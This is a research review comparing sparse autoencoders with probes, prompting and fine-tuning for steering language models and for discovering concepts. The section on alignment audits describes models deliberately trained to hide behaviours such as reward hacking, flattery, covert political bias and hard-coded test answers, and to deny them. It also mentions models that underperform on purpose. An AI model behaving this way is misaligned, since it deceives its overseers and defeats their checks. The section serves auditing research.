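score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1), or 1.5. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, because the harmonic mean counts as zero when any part is zero. Ordinary averages would be 1.67 and 1.33, so the second answer would score only slightly lower than the first despite its zero.

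Jørgensen and Hansen publish steered answers that show both cases. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 9B how to say "good evening" in French while strengthening a latent for alcohol. The model answered "Bonsoir", then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave the answer 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 1.5 overall. When they strengthened a latent for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model produced a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 2 for concept but 0 for instruction and 0 overall.

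A steering edit that is too weak leaves the concept out of the output, and one that is too strong produces output that doesn't follow the request or is ungrammatical. A method scores well only if some strength in between avoids both problems.

### Prompting wins, and good detectors steer badly

| Method | Mean steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
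| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

If every answer scored either 0 or 1.5, the average scores would mean that about one answer in nine succeeded with the SAE and about six in ten with prompting. Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on Gemma 2 2B to 1.07 on 9B, while the SAE's score barely changed.

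Prompting's high score is perhaps unsurprising, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this can make the comparison seem unfair, and it is a good reason not to judge the quality of a direction against prompting's score. The comparison still matters to someone who wants to change a model's output and can use a prompt. The comparison with ReFT-r1 is more informative, because ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction to the activations and scored more than three times as high as the SAE.

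The methods ranked very differently on detection and steering. The linear probe was almost the best at detection but the worst of these methods at steering. SAE-A scored 0.22 higher than the SAE on detection but no higher on steering.

A small example shows how a perfect detector can be a poor direction to add. Suppose a concept with strength f adds f × (1, 0) to the activation, and an unrelated property with strength g adds g × (1, 1). The activation is then (f + g, g). Subtracting the second entry from the first gives exactly f, so a probe with direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly. But

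(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1)

so adding the probe's direction adds two units of the concept and also removes one unit of the unrelated property. Difference-in-means would find the correct direction, (1, 0), as long as the unrelated property is equally strong in both sets of texts.

This may partly explain why difference-in-means steers better than the probe, but its score of 0.239 is still low. The average difference between two sets of texts includes everything that tends to accompany the concept, and some of that may have no effect on what the model writes next. ReFT-r1 and the fine-tuning methods are trained on the model's output, so they keep only directions that change it. An SAE is trained on reconstruction and gets no feedback from the model's output.

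### Weaknesses in the design

Wu and colleagues caution that the quality of the automatic labels may limit the SAE's scores. If a label is wrong, the judge looks for a concept that the latent never represented. The test measures the SAE, label and edit together, and someone browsing Neuronpedia would rely on all three, but a low score doesn't show which of them failed.

Another objection is that Wu and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with SAEs trained on the base model. However, the SAEs for the 9B model were trained on the chat version, and they steered no better on average. The mismatch may have lowered some scores, but it can't be the main cause of the poor result.

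The artificial judge has held up reasonably well. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes a check in which five people each rated 30 steered answers from six methods. The judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings (0.58) about as well as the human ratings correlated with each other (0.57). A correlation of this size makes any single rating unreliable, but the averages cover thousands of answers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a larger check, with 23 raters and 296 answers, in which people and the judge ranked five methods in the same order, although the judge was stricter about fluency.

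Agreement on rankings doesn't rule out errors on particular kinds of answer. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that the judge scored 0 for the concept even though it was plainly present. In one, a latent for ornithology turned Walt Disney's biography into the life of a "mousey-looking bird" that grew up among finches. In another, a latent for Spain produced a Spanish comment in a piece of code. Such errors probably lower the scores of latents more than those of prompts, because a prompt names the concept outright, while a latent often brings in something close to it. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate answers more generously than the judge did, but the trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favours some methods.

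The AxBench preprint also contradicts itself in two places. It reports different win rates, which measure how often a method beats SAEs in a direct comparison. The text gives 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for difference-in-means, while the table gives 81.8% and 58.7%. Both methods beat SAEs either way. The preprint also gives two accounts of how detectors combine their token values into a score for the whole text. They take the highest value according to the method description, but the average according to the results section. This difference could matter more for SAEs. If a latent has a value of 8 on two tokens of a 100-token text and 0 on the rest, its highest value is 8 and its average is 0.16. Averaging would then score a short, clear mention of a concept lower than a faint response spread over the whole text.

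Finally, the task is unusual. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench's concepts are often very narrow and aren't organized by topic or generality, and that its requests are sampled at random rather than chosen to test particular concepts. A top score often means inserting something irrelevant, like the warning about alcohol, without spoiling the answer. This is a fair test of control, but few people would want such answers in practice.

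### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench's criterion for choosing latents was wrong. They distinguish the text that makes a latent fire, which the usual label describes, from the latent's effect on what the model writes.

A latent's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. The logit lens finds these 20 by multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the model's final output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

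The output score measures what happens when they strengthen the latent. They give the model the neutral opening "In my experience,", raise the latent's value sharply, and look at the model's predictions for the next token. Of the 20 listed tokens, they take the one the model now ranks highest. If it has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the latent strengthened − P without it

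Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor reduces the value for a token ranked 100th by only 0.04%. In practice, the output score is close to the increase in the token's probability. Computing the score requires no examples of the concept and takes about six seconds per latent on one graphics card.

Two latents show the difference. One in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it produced a sentence about a girl's hair. In both Gemma models, high input scores were common in the early layers and high output scores in the late ones, and few latents had both.

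In their first test, Arad and colleagues counted how many of the 20 tokens appeared in steered text. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing latents at random made no real difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score measures whether the latent promotes one of those tokens. AxBench is a more independent test because it scores answers against the label.

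The table shows their results on the 9B model, along with the scores that Wu and colleagues had published.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
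| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. The improvement is real, but most of the claim depends on comparing their scores with those of Wu and colleagues. The strictest filter multiplied their own unfiltered SAE's score by 1.9 in layer 20 but by only 1.2 in layer 31, where the unfiltered SAE already scored nearly as high as ReFT-r1. They also report that the filtered SAE reached 90.7% of the best comparable method's score in layer 20, but that percentage matches a comparison with LoRA. Compared with ReFT-r1, it would be 87%.

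Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they sampled different requests or the language-model judge is unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another cause is the order of the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues compute the harmonic mean of the three scores for each answer and then average the results, while Arad and colleagues average each score over a concept's answers and then take the harmonic mean.

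Suppose one answer has the concept but ignores the request, with scores of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the opposite, with 0, 2 and 2. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer first, so both answers score 0 and the average is 0. If the scores are averaged first, the averages are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 3 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1/2), or 1.2, even though neither answer was good. Averaging first can never lower the result, and it raises it most when steering fails in different ways on different requests. ReFT-r1 and LoRA would probably also have scored higher if their scores had been averaged first, but Arad and colleagues took those two methods' results from the original paper.

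A second problem is that the filter removes concepts along with latents. The filtered score covers only concepts whose latent passed, while the scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting cover the full list. A latent passes when it strongly promotes particular words, and concepts tied to particular words may be easier for every method. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to run the other methods on the surviving concepts, with the same judge and the same arithmetic. However, the SAE latents were at a disadvantage because Arad and colleagues passed the edited reconstruction to the model without adding back the SAE's error, which slightly damaged the model.

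### Relabelling latents with Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen kept AxBench's judge and arithmetic but replaced its labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fires, and predicted a tag whenever that share exceeded a threshold. They then looked for the latent-tag pairs that agreed best.

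Ordinary F1 would make rare and common tags hard to compare, so they used a calibrated version that pretends every tag has the same frequency, π₀. If a tag's real frequency is π, then

calibrated F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + c × FP + FN)

c = (1 − π₀)π ÷ (π₀(1 − π))

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. They set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, c is about 10, so each false alarm counts ten times. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag, and a latent flags 60 of them along with 20 others. Its ordinary F1 is 120 ÷ (120 + 20 + 40), or 0.67, but its calibrated F1 is only 0.33.

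The tags are incomplete, so some of the false alarms being penalised are really posts that mention the topic without a tag. Jørgensen and Hansen think the penalty helps for this reason. It favours a high threshold, which picks out posts that are mainly about the topic and ignores those that mention it in passing.

They kept tags that occur at least 50 times and latents with an output score of at least 0.001, then took the 50 best pairs from each forum. For every pair, they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on 20 requests, holding the latent at a fixed value throughout the text. They tried values from 100 to 575 and chose the best one for each latent. They used one set of answers to choose the value and another to score it. They say Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all latents.

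On several forums, the SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. The result held in layer 17 as well as in layer 32, which is reassuring because Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned the procedure only on layer 32. However, they could not steer another model, Llama 3.1 8B, well with the SAEs available for it.

Unlike Arad and colleagues, they ran a control to check whether their scores were comparable with the original ones. They put 100 random latents, with their Neuronpedia labels, through the same evaluation, and the results were largely consistent with AxBench. The higher scores must therefore come mainly from the chosen latents and labels, not from a more lenient evaluation.

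Jørgensen and Hansen also tested their selected latents with the old Neuronpedia labels. These latents still steered better than random latents with Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from finding better latents rather than from changing the labels.

Removing the output score from the procedure lowered the results only modestly, less than the work of Arad and colleagues might suggest. But the two findings are compatible, because a threshold of 0.001 also brought only small gains in the earlier study, 0.08 in layer 20 and 0.03 in layer 31. Another possible reason is that a latent that matches a user's tag this closely is already likely to affect the output. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, since a correlation with a topic does not imply an effect on it.

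### Are the new scores comparable with the old ones?

Jørgensen and Hansen compare their SAEs with a LoRA score measured on a different list of concepts. AxBench's labels are narrow descriptions written by a language model, while theirs are short, familiar topics such as "china" and "dinosaur". Prompting, which they ran on both kinds of label, also scored higher on theirs. The new concepts are therefore easier, and LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too. They have shown that well-chosen latents, tested on these easier concepts, reach the score LoRA had on harder ones.

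Part of Jørgensen and Hansen's result holds despite this objection. On the concept score alone, the gap between SAEs and prompting was wide with Neuronpedia's labels and almost disappeared with theirs. Both methods were tested on the same concepts in each case, so easier concepts alone do not explain the change. With the right label, a latent can bring a concept into the text nearly as reliably as a prompt. The remaining difference in the overall score must then come mostly from lost fluency or relevance, which fits their description of steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model.

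Other work confirms that the choice of concepts can matter more than the choice of method. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used AxBench's score for six kinds of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. For "evaluate", the two best methods scored 1.399 and 1.389. For "remember", every method scored below 0.51. The two best methods on "evaluate" therefore differed by only 0.01, but each scored more than 2.7 times as high on "evaluate" as on "remember".

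Supervised methods have improved since AxBench appeared, so LoRA's 2025 score is no longer the one to match. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), a team that includes four of AxBench's creators, blamed the training objective for the gap with prompting. The older objective rewards a model for reproducing answers that contain the concept. Their replacement, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. It trains the model to prefer the answer with the concept when the direction is added, and the other answer when any component along the direction is removed. Training also varies the strength of the edit at random so that the direction works over a range of strengths.

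On four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS beat the older objective and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. When the goal was to keep a concept out of the answers, users could often get the model to ignore a written instruction, but RePS's edit to the model's activations withstood the same attacks. AxBench does not measure this resistance, and prompting's lead there doesn't extend to settings where the user works against the instruction.

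*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several methods and tasks, that the usual practice of choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best for steering. Latents whose directions lie close to that of a linear probe tend to steer about equally well, even if their statistical scores differ. The paper links this to concepts being split among several latents, and suggests including the neighbours that a statistical ranking leaves out. AxBench's SAE method used a single latent per concept, so it could not benefit from this.

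By October 2026, researchers commonly used AxBench's three scores to evaluate steering, but they were adding other measures. The instruction score reflects only whether an answer is on the topic of the request, so a wrong answer to a sum can still get full marks. *RealControlBench* (2026) argues that for reasoning and for agents that use tools, a steering test must also check whether the model still completes its task. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* combines the AxBench judge with established benchmarks for particular tasks to measure how much an edit harms the model's other abilities.

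## Finding concepts nobody has named in advance

To use a probe, a prompt or difference-in-means, a researcher must first think of a concept, such as "harmful requests" or "apple trees", and then collect examples or write an instruction. An SAE doesn't require a concept in advance. Its defenders therefore argue that the 113-dataset study and AxBench tested SAEs on the tasks where they are least useful, and that their real use is to find concepts nobody thought to look for.

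### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept. In other tasks, the concept is the answer, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline. Such a concept is "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher can't say beforehand that it answers the question. For example, surprise is a familiar idea, but a researcher may not know that headlines expressing it get more clicks.

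Peng and colleagues claim that the negative results on SAEs concern known concepts and the positive ones concern unknown concepts. For known concepts, they argue, ordinary probes have more information to work with than SAE probes, and chat models already follow instructions well. They argue that discovering unknown concepts requires a list of candidates long enough to include the right concept but short enough to search, and an SAE produces such a list without labels.

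They also argue that errors do less harm in discovery. A latent that misses many of the texts its label describes, as AxBench's latents did, is a poor detector but can still suggest a concept to a researcher. The researcher can then have a language model mark every text for that concept and test the idea directly with those marks, without using the latent's values.

This check catches false leads but not omissions. If an SAE has no latent for the concept that matters, testing the other candidates will not reveal that it is missing. Researchers can measure omissions only when they know which concepts there were to find, so systems with known answers are as useful for testing discovery as for testing recovery.

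One of the two main successes that Peng and colleagues cite is Anthropic's study of how a language model writes rhymes, which used sparse networks closely related to SAEs. After a line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active before the model began the next line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and experiments that intervened on the model gave good evidence that it does. But they don't show that researchers needed sparse latents to discover the planning. Someone who already suspected it could have trained a probe to predict the rhyme.

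Peng and colleagues concede that SAEs may yet become competitive on known concepts, citing the steering results of Arad and colleagues. They also concede that a reader who thinks the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts could accept the distinction and still see little reason to work on SAEs.

### A fair baseline for discovery

A baseline must also work without being given the concept in advance. This rules out a probe trained on labels for that concept, but a probe trained for something else can still reveal an unexpected cue, as happened with punctuation in the ChatGPT dataset. The most obvious baseline is a language model that reads the same texts, or questions the same model, and reports what stands out. Another option for collections of text is a topic model, which groups similar texts and describes each group.

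Researchers should give the methods the same data and a similar budget, and test their answers in the same way on new data. Each method should offer the same number of answers, since a long enough list will contain the right one by luck. Researchers should test the final description in words, because that is all the user of a discovery method receives.

### Auditing models with a hidden behaviour

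An alignment audit searches a model for unwanted behaviour that nobody has specified in advance. Researchers test auditing methods by training a model to have a hidden behaviour, then asking people who don't know what the behaviour is to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model they had trained to conceal its objective, which involved reward hacking (exploiting faults in the score used to train a model). Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Four teams and one model are too few to measure how much any single tool contributes, and people can't play again once they know the answer.

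Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, either with chats that demonstrate it or with invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, again in two ways. The milder method uses examples of replies with the admissions edited out. The stronger one, called KTO, also penalises the original admissions.

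The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model until it has written 25,000 tokens and then lists ten guesses. Another language model decides whether any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools.

In the basic version, the agent can only chat with the model. In the SAE version, it can also read a list of latent descriptions. To make the list, Sheshadri and colleagues ran the model on 50 general questions and took the 50 strongest latents at each token. A language model then removed descriptions that were only about grammar or formatting, along with tokens whose latents had no common theme.

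The strongest competitors were tools that send the model 20 or 100 varied prompts, written by a second language model, and show the agent all the replies. One tool has the model continue plain text without chat formatting. Another has it write the user's next message, and a third has it continue a reply whose first words are already written.

With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The three large-scale prompting tools raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. On this benchmark, SAEs added little to chat alone on any type of model, and they did worse than the prompting tools.

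The SAE's best published case involved models that criticise proposed AI regulation. In the version trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits with the plain-text tool, in 15 with the tool that sets the opening of a reply, and in 14 with activation oracles, language models trained to describe activations in words.

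In another case, the agent failed to use helpful evidence from the SAE. The list for the model that hard-codes test answers included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, and it also affected some other tools. The low SAE score therefore reflects the agent's skill as well as the quality of the latents, and a more capable investigator might learn more from the same list.

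The set-up also put SAEs at a disadvantage. The agent could give the large-scale prompting tools a hint and run them again, but its list of SAE latents came from 50 fixed questions. A behaviour that appears only when someone mentions a particular law might not activate any relevant latent on those questions. The fixed questions can't fully explain the result, because the activation oracles used them too and were among the best of the tools that read activations. The SAE also came from the original Llama model, so it may have lacked directions that the later training introduced.

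Prompting had an advantage on some models. The plain-text tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of models trained on documents with the milder concealment training. Those models had learned from plain text about their own behaviour, so having them continue plain text was a natural way to bring it out. On models trained on chats with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so prompting's lead may not carry over to models that acquire a behaviour in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors without access to a model's internals couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed. That result is a reason to want tools that read activations, but it isn't evidence that SAEs are the right ones.

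### Finding differences between two models

A related task is finding how a new version of a model differs from the old one. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAEs to produce hypotheses about these differences, such as that one model asks the user for more context more often. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a modified version of this method with one that uses no SAE.

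Both methods start with two models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts taken from real chatbot conversations. In the SAE method, the researchers run all the replies through a third model with an SAE and pick the latents that fire much more often on one model's replies than on the other's. In the baseline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, a clustering algorithm groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence.

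To test a hypothesis, a language-model judge examines pairs of replies to 500 new prompts. It decides whether the behaviour is stronger in one model's reply or absent from both. Kempf and colleagues then compute

frequency = pairs in which the behaviour appears ÷ all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the predicted model shows it more ÷ pairs in which it appears

Earlier work had combined the two into a single difference, which can hide large differences between behaviours. Suppose one behaviour appears in 20 of the 500 pairs, always in the predicted model. Another appears in all 500, in the predicted model 260 times and in the other 240 times. Both give a difference of 20 pairs, or 4 percentage points, but the first is a reliable sign of which model wrote the reply and the second is little better than chance.

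The table shows what the methods found in three comparisons. In the first two, Kempf and colleagues knew the intended difference.

| Models compared | Both methods | Only the baseline | Only the SAE method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | harmful advice | much shorter replies, invented facts | advice to pursue aggressive growth |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is female | shorter, poorer replies | invented facts | odd patterns at the end of the text |
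| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | more tables in the newer version | – | more mathematical notation, stated explicitly |

The SAE method did not beat the baseline, as the two had similar accuracy, frequency and ratings for interest. They differed mainly in how general their hypotheses were. For the Gemini models, the baseline found that the newer version uses tables to organise information, while the SAE method found more "pipe" and hyphen characters, which are used to draw tables. The baseline also detected that the altered Qwen model's replies averaged 68 tokens instead of 496, which the SAE method did not. Kempf and colleagues suggest using SAEs for fine details of wording and format, and language models for broader changes in behaviour.

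Neither method found the assumption that the user is female. Kempf and colleagues later checked the altered model's replies and found that none stated it, so no method using only the replies could have discovered it. They think a method with access to the altered model's activations might have. Their SAE lacked that access because they applied it to a different model that processed the finished replies. The result is therefore evidence about SAEs as tools for analysing text, and does not show whether an SAE on the altered model would have helped.

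### Generating hypotheses about labelled texts

The other main success that Peng and colleagues cite is their own. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the same five researchers introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that looks for concepts that predict a label, such as the star rating of a restaurant review. It has three steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE on text embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole text.
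2. Fit a regression with an L1 penalty that predicts the label from the latents, and adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents remain (or another chosen number).
3. Ask GPT-4o to describe each remaining latent, by comparing texts on which it is strongly active with texts on which it is weakly active.

Each description is then a hypothesis, such as "reviews that mention food poisoning have lower ratings". Only the last step needs a large language model, which keeps the cost low.

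A latent may predict the label well while its description does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let S be the difference in the average label between texts with and without a property, with labels scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) ÷ (the smaller share of texts on which the latent is off or the concept is absent)

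Suppose S(latent) is 0.20, the description matches the latent with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85, and the smaller share is 0.95. Then δ is 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or 0.16, and the description's S must be at least 0.04.

The limit explains why accurate descriptions matter, but it is too loose to replace a direct test. When Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of 20 latents on restaurant reviews, the best description of each latent had a median F1 of 0.79. At that level, δ is at least 0.21, which is larger than the S measured for 14 of the 15 significant hypotheses in their study of headlines. They therefore had GPT-4o mini mark whether new texts contained each described concept, and tested whether the concept's presence predicted the label.

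The HypotheSAEs paper compares its method with three others. BERTopic is a topic model that groups text embeddings. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to generate hypotheses from labelled examples, then prompts it again with examples that the earlier hypotheses got wrong. NLParam trains a small network to predict the label and uses a language model to describe the network's hidden units.

For the first test, Movva and colleagues used Wikipedia articles and US congressional bills that people had sorted into topics, so the correct answer was known. They gave a text the label 1 if it belonged to any of the 5 or 15 most common topics. The methods had to recover the topics from only the texts and this label. The table gives the average F1 between each true topic and the hypothesis matched to it.

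| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

HypotheSAEs recovered the topic of *Simpsons* episodes almost exactly, with an F1 of 0.92. For roads in the northeastern United States, it produced "a New York State Route", which was too narrow and scored 0.71. On bills, its lead over BERTopic is small, and BERTopic's descriptions were closer to the true topics, at 0.88 against 0.78 on a scale where 1 means the same topic. HypotheSAEs' much larger lead over the other two methods may be partly due to tuning. For the Wikipedia data, Movva and colleagues adjusted how they sampled example texts until the descriptions were about as specific as the known topics, but they ran HypoGeniC with its default settings.

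The second test used real data on three questions: which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, and whether a speaker in Congress was a Republican or a Democrat. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. Movva and colleagues put all 20 into one regression on new texts and counted those that were significant at p < 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20). They also measured how well the 20 hypotheses together predicted the label, using the share of variance explained for ratings and AUROC for the other two datasets.

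| Method | Headlines: significant / AUROC | Reviews: significant / variance explained | Speeches: significant / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 / 0.69 | 15 / 0.76 | 15 / 0.70 |
| BERTopic | 1 / 0.62 | 12 / 0.65 | 10 / 0.64 |
| NLParam | 5 / 0.66 | 11 / 0.58 | 8 / 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 / 0.65 | 12 / 0.78 | 5 / 0.68 |

In total, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC. HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better, but Movva and colleagues object that some of its hypotheses, such as one about disappointment with the overall experience, just restate the rating. Some of the HypotheSAEs hypotheses do the same, including one about reviews that call the food or experience mediocre.

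The count of significant hypotheses can also overstate how many different things a method has found. The regression is supposed to penalise duplicates, but with 10,000 new reviews, similar hypotheses can all be significant. Three of the 15 restaurant hypotheses describe rude or aggressive staff in slightly different words. Also, not every significant hypothesis is an insight. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", probably because Republicans held the majority and managed the timetable.

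Movva and colleagues allowed the competing language-model methods up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11.02, even though it used 20,000 examples instead of 114,000. But HypoGeniC used GPT-4o mini to propose its hypotheses, and HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to describe its latents. Movva and colleagues also designed their method around the limited number of examples that a language model could usefully read at once, and newer models can read far more. HypotheSAEs clearly beat the baselines of early 2025, but asking a current model directly for hypotheses would be a harder test.

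Two further comparisons help show whether the SAE itself contributes anything. Peng and colleagues report that describing selected entries of the text embedding, without an SAE, gave worse hypotheses. BERTopic, which started from the same embeddings and labelled its topics with the same language model, also did worse on the real datasets. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) builds topic models from SAE latents instead of word counts. It reports results comparable with other topic models on standard benchmarks and better results on abstract or short texts.

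HypotheSAEs also added to what earlier researchers had found. In a previous study of the headlines, a language model had proposed hypotheses and people had validated them. Five hypotheses from that study predicted clicks with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant ones from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant alongside the earlier five. For the speeches, 28 of 33 significant hypotheses remained significant after Movva and colleagues accounted for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to either party.

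Even here, the SAE lost information that a classifier could have used. On the headlines, a regression on all the latents had an AUROC 0.08 lower than one on the original embeddings, and a larger SAE did not help. The embeddings are therefore better for someone who only wants to predict clicks, as the probing studies would suggest. The SAE is useful to researchers looking for an explanation because its latents can be put into words.
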